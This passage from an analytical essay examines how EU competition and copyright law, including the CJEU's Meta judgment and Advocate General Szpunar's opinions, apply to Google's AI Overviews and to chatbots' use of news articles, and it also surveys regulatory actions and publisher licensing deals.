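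The new opt-out has changed the case. In July 2026, the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire, due on 28 August, asking whether they planned to use it and what would make them do so. The News International's *EU antitrust regulators Quiz Publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026) describes questions about the commercial factors behind that choice. It is sensible to ask for reasons, because publishers who don't use the opt-out might like being in the summaries or might be unable to afford to leave.

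Five French publishing and digital marketing organisations then filed a complaint to add evidence from France, where Google had launched the features on 22 July. In their joint statement of 29 October, they called themselves the largest coalition of French website publishers ever to take part in such a procedure (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). They objected that publishers have no effective control over the use of their content. The statement included no traffic figures, and the organisations have not published the complaint.

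The investigation was still open in November 2026. It could end in fines of up to 10 percent of Google's worldwide annual revenue, or in binding changes to Google's products. Changes that reduced what publishers lose by refusing would help them more than a fine, which would go to the public budget.

The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, has not yet filled the gap. In July 2026, the Commission fined Google 460 million euros under the act and ordered it to change how it treats nine of its own services in search. The finding did not cover AI Overviews, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*.

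#### National authorities, and the UK

The French competition authority has been pressing Google over payments to publishers since 2020. In 2024 it fined Google 250 million euros for breaking commitments made in that case, partly because of Bard, the chatbot at issue in *Like Company*, which is now called Gemini. ICLE reports that the authority faulted Google for not telling publishers that Bard was using their content, and for giving them no way to refuse without affecting how their content appeared on Google's other services. The second finding is close to Schrepel's point about outside options.

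The UK went further in June 2026, when its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) required Google to let publishers decide whether AI search features could use their content to ground answers. Publishers must also be able to refuse the use of their content for training and fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of material. The CMA added fine-tuning after publishers objected that Google could otherwise get round the rule. It later required Google to rank search results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including within AI Overviews.

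The Court of Justice's judgment will not bind British courts, and the CMA's order does not protect publishers in Hungary. The order has still had an effect there, because Google announced its worldwide opt-out on the same day. A regulator can enforce the opt-out for British publishers, but EU publishers depend on Google to keep offering it unless the Commission makes it compulsory.

*Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an interim order issued by the Turkish competition authority on 8 October 2026 lets news sites leave Google's AI summaries and stay in search. The order also gives them non-discriminatory terms for the use of their content, based on its value. It has no force in the EU, but it shows that a competition authority can require more than an opt-out.

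#### What competition law leaves out

ICLE argues that competition law is the wrong way to get publishers paid, and gives three examples. A new AI company without a dominant position could summarise the same articles and take the same readers. Google could offer summaries through Gemini as a separate product, in a market where it might not be dominant. Google could also license content from a few large publishers without having to offer every other publisher a deal.

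*Like Company* is about the Gemini chatbot, while the Commission is investigating Google's search features. So a publisher could win a full right to refuse AI Overviews and still have no competition claim over Gemini, Perplexity or Claude. The press publishers' right applies to all these services, whatever their size.

ICLE is less persuasive when it suggests that authorities should wait until courts settle the copyright questions. Under Szpunar's tests, much of what publishers complain about would not infringe their right, so a copyright judgment would not settle whether Google put unfair pressure on them, which the Commission can investigate now.

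### Can a state make AI services pay?

The Court's Grand Chamber held in its *Meta* judgment of May 2026 that member states can help publishers negotiate, but cannot replace the right to refuse with a right to be paid.

Under the Italian law in that case, publishers and online services negotiate payment for the use of press articles. If they fail to agree, the communications regulator AGCOM sets the "fair compensation". The service must supply the data needed to calculate it and must not make the publisher's articles less visible in search results during the talks. Meta argued that these rules conflicted with the directive and with its freedom to conduct a business.

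The Court accepted that such a system can be lawful on two conditions that Rosati considers crucial. First, publishers must keep the power to prohibit use, since the press publishers' right is "preventive" (paragraph 62). A law that let services use articles against a publisher's wishes, as long as they paid, would not satisfy the directive. Second, the service must be using the articles or intend to use them. If it does neither, a state cannot make it pay, hand over data or maintain a publisher's visibility. The Italian court must now decide whether Italy's law can be read in this way.

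Rosati disagrees with some early comments that presented the judgment as a victory for the media over large technology companies. A right to compensation even when their work isn't used would have been worth far more to publishers. But the rule on visibility could still help them considerably. In the model above, it reduces *c*, the cost of refusing, at least while the talks last, so a newspaper can hold out for a better price without fear of losing its search readers.

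Szpunar's opinion of 19 November 2026 in *Streamz*, the Belgian case, follows the same approach. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, he would let an administrative authority supervise negotiations and require services to disclose information, as long as the information is limited to what is necessary and publishers keep it confidential. Publishers must remain free to refuse use or allow it without payment, and both sides must be free to end negotiations without a contract.

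#### Applied to chatbots

These rules were not written for chatbots, but they could apply to them. In *Meta*, it was uncertain whether a social network "uses" articles that its members post. With live retrieval, the provider's own system fetches the article, so it is much easier to show that the provider uses it.

It is less clear whether a state could require payment for an answer that gives only facts from an open page. Szpunar regards live retrieval as an online use, but he would let providers do it freely. If publishers cannot prohibit the use, it is hard to see how a state could base compensation for it on Article 15. ICLE similarly reads *Meta* as covering only legally relevant uses, and warns that national bargaining laws may achieve little if the Article 15 right does not cover AI summaries. It says Belgium, the Czech Republic, Greece and Italy have such laws and France is considering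 one.

An Italian-style regulator could therefore probably set a price for a close retelling of the ferry article. It could also require the provider to disclose how often its chatbot had produced one, which a publisher would struggle to find out alone. It probably could not make the provider pay for a one-line answer saying that the ferry had stopped because of a crack in the hull.

### Licences for live news

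Some European publishers already sell AI companies access to current news:

- Axel Springer, the German owner of *Bild* and *Die Welt*, signed with OpenAI in December 2023. The deal lets ChatGPT answer with summaries of its articles, including paid ones, and link to them.
- *Le Monde* in France and Prisa Media, the Spanish owner of *El País*, signed with OpenAI in March 2024. *Le Monde* later made agreements with Perplexity and Meta as well.
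- Schibsted, a Norwegian media group, signed with OpenAI in February 2025.
- The news agency AFP agreed in January 2025 to supply its stories to Le Chat, the chatbot of the French company Mistral.
- *Der Spiegel* and *El País* joined a pilot in December 2025 in which Google pays publishers and tests AI features, such as article summaries, on their Google News pages.

The companies have kept most of the terms confidential, so outsiders cannot tell what an article is worth or whether every deal is still in force. Several of the deals also cover training or access to AI tools, so it is hard to isolate the price of live retrieval.

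All these sellers are large or well known or, like AFP, supply news to many other outlets. This fits the first row of the model better than it fits point 235's claim about publishers in general. A company pays for articles it cannot easily replace, text behind a paywall, or a well-known name that makes its answers look more reliable. A free local site offers none of these unless it is the only one reporting on its area and enough people ask about that area.

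Smaller publishers could improve their position by negotiating together. A chatbot can do without one Danish newspaper, but it could not easily answer questions about Danish news if nearly all of them refused. Denmark's publishers have formed a collective organisation, DPCMO, to negotiate for them, and in 2023 it reached agreements with Google and Microsoft over the use of articles in search. Competition law limits how far rivals may coordinate prices or boycotts, so publishers elsewhere would need legal advice before copying this approach.

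A licence also leaves open how publishers and journalists divide the money. Article 15(5) of the directive entitles journalists to an appropriate share of what publishers earn from the right, but does not specify the share. This was part of the European Copyright Society's worry about a licensing economy. What the reporter who found out about the ferry receives would depend on that share as well as on what the newspaper charges.

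### Reactions to the opinion

Google focused on the parts of the opinion that suited it, welcoming Szpunar's view of training and pointing to the controls Google offers publishers. Those controls are a fair answer to the complaint that publishers cannot refuse, but not to the complaint that they are not paid.

Publishers' organisations set out their position in the French complaint of 29 October, shortly before the opinion. They want effective control over the use of their articles and object to summaries that replace visits to their sites. Szpunar gives them part of what they want by rejecting implied consent, which Rijo counts as a gain for publishers. But Szpunar's tests would still allow most short factual summaries, including many of those the French groups object to.

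A ruling against Google could force it to pay fees, as Reuters suggested when it presented the opinion as a setback for the company. Reuters also suggested that the fees might be a lifeline for online media. But payment would not follow automatically, because the judgment would not set a fee and Google could comply by making Gemini's answers less like the articles or by leaving some publishers out. Being left out may be the worse result for a publisher that wants to be paid.
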